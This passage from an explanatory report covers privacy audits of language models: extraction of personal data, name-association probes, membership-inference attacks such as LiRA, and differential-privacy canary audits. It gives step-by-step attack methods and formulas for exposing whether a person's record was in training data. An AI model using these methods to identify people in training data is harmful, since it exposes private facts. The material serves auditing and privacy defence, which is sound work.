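Prompts with only a name, or a name and one other detail, gave similar results. Given a prompt such as "The email of Jane Doe is", the largest model found the right address about 0.06% of the time. Of its 172 hits, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ was nearly always the person's name. The few phone hits were all in Russian, and each time the prompt included an email address that contained the phone number.

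Luo and colleagues also tried prompts with no personal details, such as a request to list some phone numbers. About 0.3% of the phone numbers that the largest model produced were real, which they consider negligible, but that was still 2,074 numbers. Some random strings of digits will match a real number, so we can't tell how many of these the model had memorised without a guessing baseline here too.

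### Where the cue test could miss real recall

A few of the hits do look like recall. Luo and colleagues write that phone hits occurred only at high overlap, but their counts by language for the largest model include an English hit with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. There is also a Belarusian email hit with an overlap of zero. Three cases in roughly 50,000 records would be equivalent to about one case among the 16,826 outside records, far too few to show up when comparing hit rates, though they would still matter to the three people concerned.

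The models are also small by current standards, and memorisation tends to increase with size. Luo and colleagues used greedy decoding when the prompt was a person's name or the text before an address or number. Hayes and colleagues found that greedy decoding can miss most of what repeated sampling extracts. When Luo and colleagues repeated their test on the Enron emails with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses. This gap is much smaller than in the multilingual models, so cues may explain less of the leakage in GPT-J.

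The results also do not apply to fine-tuning, which Luo and colleagues did not study. Noor and colleagues found that leakage in fine-tuning rose steeply with the number of times a value was repeated, which guessing cannot explain.

A more basic problem is that a model can memorise an address it could also have guessed. Suppose that a model trained without Jane's record would give jane.doe@acme.com a probability of 30%, with the rest going to alternatives such as jdoe@acme.com, and that training on her record raises this to 95%. The model has memorised the address by this report's definition, but the cue test would exclude it because the overlap is 1. An audit that used only low-overlap targets would ignore most company email addresses. A low hit rate after controlling for cues therefore means that the audit found little clear evidence of memorisation, though the model may still have memorised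 a lot.

Overlap can also be low when the answer is easy to guess. With the prompt "Jane Doe, Acme Ltd", a Gmail address made from Jane's full name has an overlap of only 0.67, because "gmail" is not in the prompt. But Gmail is so common that a model can guess it without a cue. Comparing training records with outside records of the same kind handles both problems better than a threshold does, if the auditor has enough of each.

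### Audits that start from a name

Most people with privacy concerns about models care about more than their email address. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduced WikiMem, a set of more than 5,000 sentence templates covering 243 kinds of fact about people, such as occupation, spouse and blood type. Each template has blanks for the name and the value, as in "[name]'s profession is [value]". Staufer calls these sentences canaries, but they are only test prompts and nobody plants them in the training data.

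To test a fact, WikiMem fills in the true value and 100 false ones, and ranks them by a score. The score uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the loss before dividing by the number of tokens, so a lower NLL means a more probable sentence:

score(name, value) = [NLL(generic person, value) − NLL(name, value)] − average of [NLL(generic person, value) − NLL(similar name, value)]

The generic person is a phrase such as "this person", and the similar names are scrambled versions of the real one, such as "Enaj Doe". Staufer gives the two brackets equal weight, which means that the generic person cancels out:

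score(name, value) = average NLL(similar name, value) − NLL(name, value)

The score is therefore how much more probable the value is after the real name than after scrambled versions of it. The scrambled versions provide an imperfect baseline for guessing. "Enaj" doesn't suggest a woman as clearly as "Jane" does, so scrambling removes some of the cues the baseline should account for.

Staufer tested 15 models on five facts about each of 200 people. Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true value first 38.8% of the time for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. The gap is better evidence of recall than either figure alone, since a model could probably guess about as much from an obscure person's name as from a famous person's. If a fact counts as memorised when any one of its 11 phrasings succeeds, the rate for well-known people rises above 80%.

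WikiMem needs the probability of whole sentences, which most commercial services don't provide. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted it into the Language Model Privacy Probe (LMP2), a web tool that lets people test their own names. They first tried it on eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3, with 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Most models' answers converged on one value much more often for the famous people. Converged answers could still be wrong, though. For example, several models kept answering "ambidextrous" when tested on whether someone was left- or right-handed.

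They then had 303 EU residents use the tool with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each participant picked three of 50 features and judged the answers. Of the top answers, 45% were correct, and accuracy was at least 60% for 11 features, including sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (84%), native language (77%), eye colour (72%) and hair colour (72%).

### How much a name gives away

Some of these features would be easy to guess correctly about a stranger. One of the 11 was the number of people the participant had killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight people who chose it, presumably by answering zero. A model that always answered "heterosexual" would also do well on sexual orientation. The result for awards received, another of the 11, is based on three people.

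Names help GPT-4o guess other features. Accuracy was 50% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% among those who did not. GPT-4o was slightly less accurate for rare names (46%) than for common ones (50%). One would expect the opposite if it were recalling facts about individuals, because fewer people share a rare name.

Staufer and Morehouse infer that guessing does not fully explain the accuracy, because it was nearly twice as high for details that participants had seen or put online (61%) as for other details (32%). But the features that were easiest to guess were often online too. Sex or gender, for example, was online for 87% of the participants who chose it. Occupation was online for 83%, yet GPT-4o got it right only 7% of the time. It is hard to see why recall would work for eye colour but not for occupation.

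They also argue that GPT-4o was not just giving the most common answer, because it did well even for less common traits such as blue eyes. But the prompts may have given the answer away. LMP2 has the model complete a word, and some prompts end with the first two letters of the participant's true answer, such as "bl" for blue eyes. Other prompts end in random pairs of letters, but these always contain a vowel, so "bl" and "br" can come only from the participant's answer. The tool does compare the results with those for a generic person, but this comparison affects only a term with 5% of the weight in the ranking.

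A model with no information about a participant could therefore often complete the right colour. This would also fit the poor result for occupation, because many random pairs of letters begin the name of some job. Staufer and Morehouse could measure the effect by assigning each invented name a random eye colour, including the colour's first two letters in the prompts, and counting how often the model completes the assigned colour. Until someone does this, the 72% for eye colour is weak evidence that GPT-4o associates anything with the person's name.

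Their own validation gives another reason for caution. They ran both WikiMem and their adaptation on Llama 3.1 8B with the same well-known people. The overall rates were similar, at 47% and 54%, but the rate for sex or gender rose from 6% with WikiMem to 54% with the adaptation, and the rate for place of birth fell from 77% to 42%. An auditor would therefore get quite different answers from the two methods about which facts the model had memorised.

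Dates of birth are much better evidence of recall. GPT-4o's answers were right 83% of the time for famous people but for only two of the 44 ordinary participants who chose this feature. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of guessing a full date at less than 1 in 35,000. Even if the prompt reveals the day of the month, the odds are roughly 1 in 1,200, so lucky guesses can't explain the result for famous people.

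### What the auditors say about their own method

Staufer and colleagues list nine problems, or "frictions", with audits like theirs. The most important here is that a model can reach a correct answer in four ways. It may have memorised a record, inferred the answer from cues, combined several indirect clues from its training data, or relied on what is true of most people. The output looks the same in each case. They conclude that such audits "establish associations, not provenance". Some of their readers had taken correct answers as proof of memorisation.

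Several of the other problems arise because there isn't always a clear right answer to compare with. Many people share a name, and adding details such as a home town to the prompt can push the model towards stereotypes. People change jobs and move house, so an answer may be out of date but not exactly wrong. Some personal information, such as a judgement of someone's character, has no agreed right answer. The tool also works only in English and in Latin script.

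Another weakness is that people chose which features to test. Respondents to an earlier survey of 155 people were most concerned about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of those who used the tool tested their phone number or a medical condition. GPT-4o got none of these right, but people tested only four phone numbers and nine medical conditions. The 45% average therefore mostly describes features that people were comfortable testing.

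Readers confused a model's associations with the chat history that an assistant saves. An audit can also establish less about a chatbot that searches the web, because the chatbot may give a different answer tomorrow. And an audit that finds a problem doesn't by itself give the person a way to correct it.

### Harm without memorisation

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated privacy risk. Staufer and Morehouse would reply that the source of an association matters little to the person concerned. If a model repeatedly tells employers that a named man has a criminal conviction, he may lose work whether the model memorised a court record or inferred it from his name. The claim can harm him even if it is false, though in that case it is also a factual error.

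Inference can also reveal things a person never published. According to Staufer, Staab and others found in 2023 that large models could predict traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. A model doesn't need to have memorised anything about the writers to do this, so a test for memorisation would miss it.

This reply is right about harm, but a correct output still doesn't show memorisation. Luo and colleagues investigate whether training on a person's record caused the output, while Staufer and Morehouse investigate what a model will output about a named person. Low memorisation is good evidence that little training data leaks, but not that the model poses little risk to privacy. A high score on LMP2 is not evidence of a leak from the training data, and it may not even predict what ordinary users would see, since they don't supply the first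 two letters of the answer.

The harm an inference can do depends partly on what it adds to what people could already work out. Anyone who knows how Acme formats its email addresses can guess Jane's without a model, so the model's guess barely makes her easier to reach. A guess about her sexual orientation could do far more damage, particularly if people take it for a fact that the model found somewhere.

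The remedy also depends on whether the model memorised Jane's email address or inferred it. If the model memorised it, the developer can remove her record and retrain, or use a training method that limits the influence of any one record. If the model inferred it, removing her record will make almost no difference, and the developer would have to stop the model from giving out private individuals' email addresses, including guessed ones.

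## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Removing Jane's record helps only if the model trained on it, and an outside auditor usually cannot look that up. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The answer can be sensitive even if the model never outputs the record. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on the notes of its HIV patients, anyone who can tell that a man's notes were among them has learned his diagnosis.

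### The membership game

Researchers usually define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who knows the training data, and an auditor, who does not. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, describe a version in which each round goes roughly like this:

1. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a random record from the training data (a member). On tails, the challenger picks a similar record that the model did not train on (a non-member).
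2. The auditor receives the record and some access to the model, and calculates a score.
3. The auditor answers "member" if the score passes a chosen threshold.

Many rounds give a true positive rate and a false positive rate. If members and non-members come from the same distribution, an auditor who learns nothing from the model can expect to be right half the time. That condition is easy to break. Wang and colleagues imagine adding the same phrase to the start of every training record. An auditor could then win nearly every round by looking for the phrase, without using the model.

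### The loss test and LiRA

Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on, so the simplest test labels a record a member of the training set if its loss is below a threshold. But some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.5 on a standard email disclaimer that was not in its training data, and 2.0 on a doctor's note that was. Any threshold high enough to flag the note also flags the disclaimer. Tests that use one threshold for every record therefore cannot reliably distinguish an easy non-member from a hard member, which *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes as their main weakness.

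The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deals with this by comparing each record only with itself. To test a record x, the auditor does the following:

1. Train many reference models on data similar to the target model's, half of them with x and half without.
2. Calculate each reference model's loss on x, which gives two sets of losses.
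3. Fit a normal distribution to each set. Call them p_in (models with x) and p_out (models without x).
4. Calculate the target model's loss on x and work out how much better p_in explains it than p_out does:

ratio(x) = p_in(target's loss on x) / p_out(target's loss on x)

5. Answer "member" if the ratio is above a threshold, which the auditor sets high enough to keep false positives rare.

Suppose the reference models have an average loss of 2.0 on the doctor's note if they trained on it and 2.4 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. If the target model's loss is 2.0, the likelihood ratio is about 7.4, which is moderate evidence of membership. If its loss is 2.2, the ratio is 1, which is no evidence either way. The disclaimer has almost the same loss with and without training, so its ratio stays close to 1 and its low loss no longer counts as evidence. Counterfactual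 memorisation uses the same comparison, but here the auditor uses it to test whether the target model trained on the record.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other test of the same loss can identify more members at the same false positive rate. This assumes that the two distributions are correct, but real losses may not follow a normal distribution. Training the reference models also takes a lot of compute. An auditor can reuse them across records by training each one on a random half of the data, so that every record is in the training data of about half the models, but LiRA still works best with a hundred or more models. A variant that needs less compute uses only models trained without x and checks whether the target model's loss on x is unusually low by comparison.

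### Why a low false positive rate matters more than the average

Researchers often summarise a membership test by its area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The AUC can hide serious leaks. Suppose a test identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is only 0.505, but if the model was trained on the files of 100,000 patients, the test exposes 1,000 of them. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that "privacy is not an average case metric" and recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. By that measure, LiRA was ten times as powerful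 as earlier attacks.

The two measures can rank tests in opposite orders. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested the simple loss threshold and the version of LiRA that needs less computation on an image classifier. The loss threshold had the higher AUC, 0.60 against 0.56. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught only 0.1% of members, the same as guessing, while LiRA caught 3.3%.

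False positives matter even more when few of the candidates are members. If π is the share of candidates that are members, then

share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take a test with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and give it 100,000 candidates. If half of them are members, it flags 2,500 members and 50 non-members, so a flag is right 98% of the time. If only one in a hundred is a member, it flags 50 members and 99 non-members, and a flag is right 34% of the time. The test and the model are the same in both cases.

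The coin flip in the membership game sets π, the prior probability that a record was in the training set, at one half, which is rarely realistic. When an auditor checks whether a hospital's model trained on a particular man's notes, the pool of candidates might be all the patients in the region, and the auditor may not know what share of them were in the training set. Jebreel and colleagues suggest trying several plausible values of π.

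An outsider also has trouble setting the threshold. Most studies set it using the target model's own members and non-members, which an outsider does not have. Jebreel and colleagues set it using only the reference models. For an image classifier trained with standard techniques to limit overfitting (fitting the training data too closely), they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average, but the rate varied greatly between target models. When one in a hundred candidate records was a member, about 67% of the flagged records were members on average, while the usual method would have suggested 100%.

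### Tests that succeeded without using the model

Developers of large language models rarely set aside a random part of the data for auditors, so researchers have had to assemble non-members afterwards. A common method was to treat text written before the training data was collected as members and text written later as non-members. The WikiMIA dataset, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events, with members from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onwards.

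*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that a benchmark meant to test whether a model trained on a page can instead test when the page was written. The paper's "blind" tests look only at the text and never query a model. On WikiMIA, the best published attack caught 43% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. Checking whether a page mentioned a date in 2023 or later caught 52%, and a classifier that counted words caught 95%.

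Das and colleagues beat the best published result on all eight datasets, although on some the margin was tiny. More careful matching of members and non-members did not solve the problem. One team had compared physics, mathematics and computing papers posted on a preprint server in February 2023 with those posted in March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a label from a conference with a March deadline. Another team had translated foreign image captions into English to serve as non-members, but certain Russian letters appeared much more often in the members' captions.

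These results mean that the experiments could not have distinguished memorisation from a difference in dates or wording, though the published attacks may still have detected some memorisation. The problem has continued since the warning. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports similar checks on newer text and image datasets and finds severe differences between members and non-members in most of them.

Wang and colleagues found a way to make a fair comparison with open models whose developers published the training data, its order, and copies of the model saved during training. They took a copy of Pythia saved partway through training and used text from before that point as members and text from after it as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two sets differ only by chance. Blind tests scored AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, as did nearly all of the six published attacks they tried on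 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. None of the attacks did significantly better than chance.

A newer benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), found somewhat better results. It tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, after matching members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. One of the best was also among the simplest and compared the model's loss with how much a standard program can compress the text. This attack scored 0.59 on pre-training data and 0.78 on data from a later stage, mostly because the later data included curated maths problems, which were much easier to detect than other text. Larger models were easier to attack up to 13 billion parameters, but not beyond. When Shi and colleagues deliberately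 mismatched members and non-members, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, more than the 0.18 gap between the best attacks and guessing.

Even 0.59 may be slightly too high. Shi and colleagues removed non-members that shared many 13-token sequences with the training data, so that no non-member was a near-copy of a member. But a member could still contain passages that appear on many other pages, and the model would predict those well even if it had not trained on that record. A word-counting test would not detect this difference. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a control that probably would. It runs the same test, with the same labels, on a model that trained on neither the members nor the non-members. Any success on that model must come from the data, so only the target model's additional success counts as evidence of membership.

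### LiRA on thousands of language models

Most of the attacks in these benchmarks need little compute because they train no reference models. Their failure on pre-training data could mean that large language models leak little about membership, or only that the attacks are weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, by running LiRA at a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from a public web collection, and used 128 reference models for each main attack.

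LiRA worked only weakly on models trained in the ordinary way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to their size. Its AUC stayed below 0.7. Adding reference models raised the AUC, from 0.59 with four to 0.68 with 64 for a model with 140 million parameters. An auditor who can train only a few should therefore expect a weaker result than an attacker with more computing power could get on the same model.

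Repeating training data made membership easier to detect, much as Noor and colleagues found for extraction after fine-tuning. Hayes and colleagues trained one model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. In a separate experiment with ten passes, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. But the second pass over the half dataset did not significantly improve detection at very low false positive rates, where identifications are confident and matter most for privacy.

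Larger models leaked more when trained on the same amount of data. For a given model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with a training set of about a million examples and fell below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger sets. LiRA also did better on records that came late in training, and often on longer ones.

An attack with an AUC above 0.5 can still be unreliable for any one person's record. Hayes and colleagues repeated their attacks with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data, and the answers for many records flipped from one run to the next. For these records, LiRA did no better than random guessing, even though it clearly beat chance on average.

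They also found no correlation between membership scores and extraction. They took the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members of one model's training data, 713 of which were members, and calculated how hard it would be to extract each one from its first 50 tokens. Extracting even the easiest member would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A membership test can therefore identify a training record that the model is very unlikely to output. Al Sahili and colleagues similarly found that, for an attacker trying to pick the right completion out of 20, most membership scores did no better than choosing the most probable one.

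Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve. That is reasonable for attacks that use the loss on the whole text, but an attack that looks at individual tokens could do better, because LiRA is the best test only for the number it starts from, which here is the whole-text loss. Hayes and colleagues also used small models. Shi and colleagues found no further gain between 13 and 32 billion parameters, which is somewhat reassuring about larger models, but nobody has trained 128 reference models of that size.

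### Ranking records and singling them out

Jebreel and colleagues found the same instability in image classifiers and measured it in more detail. They ran LiRA 12 times with 256 reference models per run, changing only the random seed, and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. LiRA flagged 4,833 training images in at least one run, but only 367 of them in all 12. A developer who removed the images flagged in one run would have missed, on average, nearly 40% of those that a second run would flag.

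The order of the scores varied less between runs. When Jebreel and colleagues ranked all 50,000 images by how much training on them changed the likelihood ratio, the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of about 0.83. About 330 of the 500 most exposed images in one run were also in the top 500 in another, and those that dropped out usually ranked only slightly below it. LiRA is therefore much better suited to choosing a broad group of records for extra protection than to telling a particular person that a model trained on their data.

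Jebreel and colleagues also found that LiRA depends heavily on overfitting. On one image dataset, it identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Standard measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%, and starting from a pre-trained model cut it to 0.5%. Both changes also raised accuracy on new images. LiRA's success correlated closely with the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data, so developers can use this ratio as a rough warning of vulnerability without training any reference models. The experiments did not include language models, so the exact figures do not apply to them.

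### Fine-tuned models

Membership tests work much better on fine-tuned language models because fine-tuning sets are small and the model often goes through them several times. The auditor may also have the version from just before fine-tuning to use as a reference model. With it, the auditor can measure how predictable a record was to begin with and see what fine-tuning changed.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, built an attack on this comparison. It looks only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top choice is not the actual next token. If the model trained on the text, fine-tuning will usually have made the correct token more probable there, even though another token is still ahead. The attack adds up the rises and falls in the log probability of the correct tokens at these positions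 and divides one by the other:

score = total of the rises / total of the falls

If the rises add up to 6 and the falls to 2, the score is 3. The attack needs only one run of each model and no training.

On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack detected 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 14.0%, compared with 1.8%. An audit using the older attack would have greatly underestimated the leak. However, if only one in a hundred candidates were a member, only about 40% of the records flagged at the 1% false positive rate would be members.

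The fine-tuning method made a large difference. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. On the same news articles, Ilić and colleagues identified 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning of GPT-2 and 1.5% after LoRA. For Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. LoRA does not guarantee privacy, however, because the attack still identified 46.7% of members from Llama 2 on a different set of news articles.

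Results also vary with the data. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports attacks on three models fine-tuned on medical and news text. At a false positive rate of 1%, its best attack identified between 27% and 54% of members in one set of medical instructions, but only 12% to 17% in a second healthcare dataset. A word-counting test identified about 1% in both, the rate expected from guessing, so differences in wording between members and non-members are unlikely to explain the attack's success.

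An attack on a fine-tuned model can be much less accurate without the version from before fine-tuning. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested an attack on two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in tokens over a series of steps. The attack reached AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 with the earlier version, and 0.61 and 0.64 without it. Outsiders can get the earlier version if it was openly released and they know which model it was. When a company fine-tunes its own unreleased model, they don't have that version, and the company's API may also not return the token probabilities that these attacks need.

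### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence from single records can become strong when combined. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined the scores of many paragraphs to test whole documents and datasets, and succeeded on both pre-trained and fine-tuned models. If paragraphs from the training data score on average 0.2 standard deviations higher than other paragraphs, a single paragraph's score gives an AUC of about 0.56. Averaging the scores of 400 independent paragraphs shrinks the noise by a factor of 20, so the gap becomes four standard deviations and is easy to detect.

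Testing a whole collection helps a newspaper find out whether a model was trained on its archive, but it doesn't help a woman whose phone number appears on one page. It also magnifies any flaw in the comparison, because slight differences in date or style between the two collections add up in the same way as real evidence of membership. It therefore needs a blind baseline at least as much as a test of a single record does.

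### What a weak result allows an auditor to say

If an auditor tests a pre-trained model using a fair comparison and gets an AUC of 0.55, they can say that this attack, with this access, could not tell most members from non-members. That is some reassurance to people who worry that a stranger could prove their data was in the training set. But a few records may be much more exposed than the rest, so the auditor should also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

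The auditor cannot say that a particular record was absent from the training data. If a record has an even chance of being a member and the earlier test (5% true positive rate, 0.1% false positive rate) does not flag it, the chance that it is a member drops only from 50% to 49%. The auditor also cannot say that the model will not output the record, because checking that requires an extraction test.

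The value of a weak result on a fine-tuned model depends heavily on the attack. Suppose a record has a 50% chance of being a member before the test. If the test catches 99% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, as on the fully fine-tuned Llama 2, that chance falls to about 1% when the record is not flagged. If the test catches 17%, as on the healthcare data, the chance falls only to about 46%. A low score from a simple loss threshold, or from any attack that doesn't use the earlier version of the model, is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning was private.

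The auditor can tell these cases apart only by trying the attack on records whose membership is already known. The developer can supply a list of members and comparable records it held back at random. Otherwise, the auditor can plant canaries before training, which also lets the auditor turn the attack's success rates into a bound on epsilon.

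## Planted test records and differential privacy

Epsilon is the main number in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training procedure produces. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ by a single record, and a training procedure M with some randomness in it, so that two runs on the same data give different models. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

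Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S could be the set of models that answer a question about Jane with her real phone number. Suppose training without her record produces such a model with a probability of one in a million. If ε is 2, the probability when training with her record is at most about 7.4 in a million (e² ≈ 7.4), plus δ. If ε is 8, the factor is about 3,000, so the guarantee is much weaker.

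The limit applies to membership too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a man's notes were in the training data. Leaving δ aside, studying the model can raise this to at most 73% if ε is 1, 88% if ε is 2, and 99.97% if ε is 8.

δ is an allowance for results that break the limit, and it has to be tiny. Imagine a procedure that publishes each record in full with a probability of one in a million and otherwise reveals nothing. It satisfies the definition with an ε of zero and a δ of one in a million, yet with a million patients it would expose one of them on average. Researchers call the guarantee pure when δ is zero.

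### Clipping and noise

Developers usually get this guarantee from a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step of ordinary training, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (how to change the weights to lower the loss on it), and moves the weights by a small multiple of the average. DP-SGD first clips the gradients, scaling down any that is longer than a limit C. It then adds random noise:

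step = (sum of clipped gradients + noise with standard deviation σC) / batch size

The noise makes any one clipped example's contribution hard to detect, and clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee. Every step adds a little privacy loss, so the developer has to add up the loss across steps to get ε for the whole run. DP-SGD also picks its batches at random, which lowers ε because an observer cannot tell which steps used a given record.

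The noise added for differential privacy doesn't grow with the batch, so very large batches dilute it. Google pre-trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, using about 518,000 sequences per step for 100,000 steps (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025).

### What counts as one record

Differential privacy protects one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. It could be an email, a fixed length of text, or everything one user wrote. If a company fine-tunes on 40 emails from the same customer with an ε of 2 per email, the simplest bound for all 40 is an ε of 80, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee.

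Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, calculate exactly how fast the protection of pure differential privacy weakens as a record is repeated in the training data. Their limits apply to any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct phone number. If ε is 1, training on one copy of the record can raise the average score by at most 0.46, two copies by at most 0.63, and ten copies by at most 0.99.

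Making the user the unit of privacy protects the customer's 40 emails as a group, but it doesn't protect what other people wrote about the customer. In web text, that may be most of what a model can learn about someone.

### A canary audit, step by step

A developer's ε comes from a proof, and the proof only applies if the software does what the developer thinks it does. An auditor can check the claim from the other side by measuring how much the training reveals about canaries:

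1. Write a set of canaries, all generated in the same way, such as short records that each contain a random code.
2. Add a random half of them to the training data and keep the other half as controls.
3. Train the model as usual.
4. Score every canary. A simple score is how much training raised the log probability of its text.
5. Flag the canaries that score above a threshold, which gives a true positive rate (TPR) for the planted canaries and a false positive rate (FPR) for the controls.
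6. Convert the two rates into a lower bound on ε.

Choosing the half at random avoids the differences in date and wording that spoiled many membership benchmarks.

The conversion follows from the definition. Let S be the set of models on which the test flags a given canary. A model trained with the canary falls into S with probability TPR, and one trained without it with probability FPR. Differential privacy therefore requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to the formula that Melis and colleagues use in PrivacyGuard:

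ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the test flags 30% of the planted canaries and 1% of the controls, and δ is small enough to ignore. The ratio of these rates is 30, and ln 30 is about 3.4. This result would cast doubt on a developer's claim that ε is 2.

These rates are only estimates. With 1,000 canaries in each group, the test flagged 300 planted canaries and 10 controls. The lower 95% confidence limit on the true positive rate is about 27.6%, and the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 1.7%. Using these limits reduces the bound on ε to about 2.8. Most of the drop comes from the false positive rate, which is based on only ten flagged controls. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the auditor can have only 90% confidence in the bound. With this many canaries, even a test that flagged every planted canary and no controls would give a bound of only about 5.8.

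An auditor can easily overstate the result by trying many thresholds and reporting the best one. PrivacyGuard's simpler method repeatedly resamples the canaries, tries nearly 400 thresholds and reports the highest upper confidence limit. That figure may be useful as a warning, but it isn't a lower bound on ε at 95% confidence.

### Auditing in a single training run

The calculation above assumes the canaries are independent. They would be if each result came from a separately trained model. Early audits worked this way, training many models with and without a canary. One method described in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) needs thousands of training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

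Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to audit differential privacy with a single training run. They flip a separate coin for each planted test record, or canary, to decide whether to include it in the training data, train once, and rank the canaries by score. The auditor guesses that the top-ranked canaries were included and the bottom-ranked ones were left out, and can abstain on unclear cases. The coin flips provide the randomness that would otherwise have to come from repeated training.

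Under pure differential privacy, the number of correct guesses can do no better than a series of independent guesses that are each right with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

If each canary (a planted test record) has a 50% chance of being included in the training data, differential privacy limits how often an auditor can correctly guess whether it was included. The limit is 50% if ε is 0, 73% if ε is 1 and 98% if ε is 4. These limits hold even though canaries in the same model affect one another. If the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 85 right, the limit is at least 78% with 95% confidence, so ε is at least about 1.25.

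Abstaining helps because it limits the guesses to the clearest cases, but having fewer guesses also limits how large an ε the audit can establish. If all 100 guesses were right, the auditor could conclude with 99% confidence only that ε is at least about 3. Such an audit could never confirm that a proved ε of 4 is accurate, however badly the model leaked. Newer methods get more information from the same run. *Let's Ask Gauss*, for example, fits a normal distribution to the canaries' scores instead of counting guesses.

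### Choosing better canaries

Developers often tested their models with canaries made of random tokens and found little memorisation, while other researchers were extracting real training data from language models. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that the choice of canaries explains this discrepancy, because models memorise some other kinds of text more easily than random tokens.

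The canaries consist of a prefix and a secret, usually a single token. The secrets tested were rare tokens, tokens that seldom follow the preceding one, tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and new tokens added to the vocabulary and used nowhere else. A new token works well because nothing else in the training data affects how the model handles it, so any change must come from the canary.

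On a small Qwen model fine-tuned without privacy, a plain loss threshold caught 4.2% of random canaries at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 15% of canaries with rare tokens and 49.6% of those with new tokens. Without allowing for sampling error, the formula gives an ε of about 1.4 for the random canaries and 3.9 for those with new tokens. The attack was the same each time, so the whole difference comes from the canaries.

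Panda and colleagues then audited versions of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned privately with a proved ε of 4. They used 1,000 canaries, a single run and 100 guesses. The average lower bound on ε was 0.97 with new-token canaries and 0.09 with random ones. They describe this as the first audit of a language model to get a meaningful result without training extra models or watching the training.

The audit needed favourable conditions to find even that much. The model trained on each canary about 100 times, and only on the secret rather than the whole text. When the model trained on each canary only about once, the audit found nothing, although the proved ε was still 4. It also found nothing when training covered the whole text. An auditor who had tried either of the last two set-ups alone could easily have reported that the model leaked nothing measurable.

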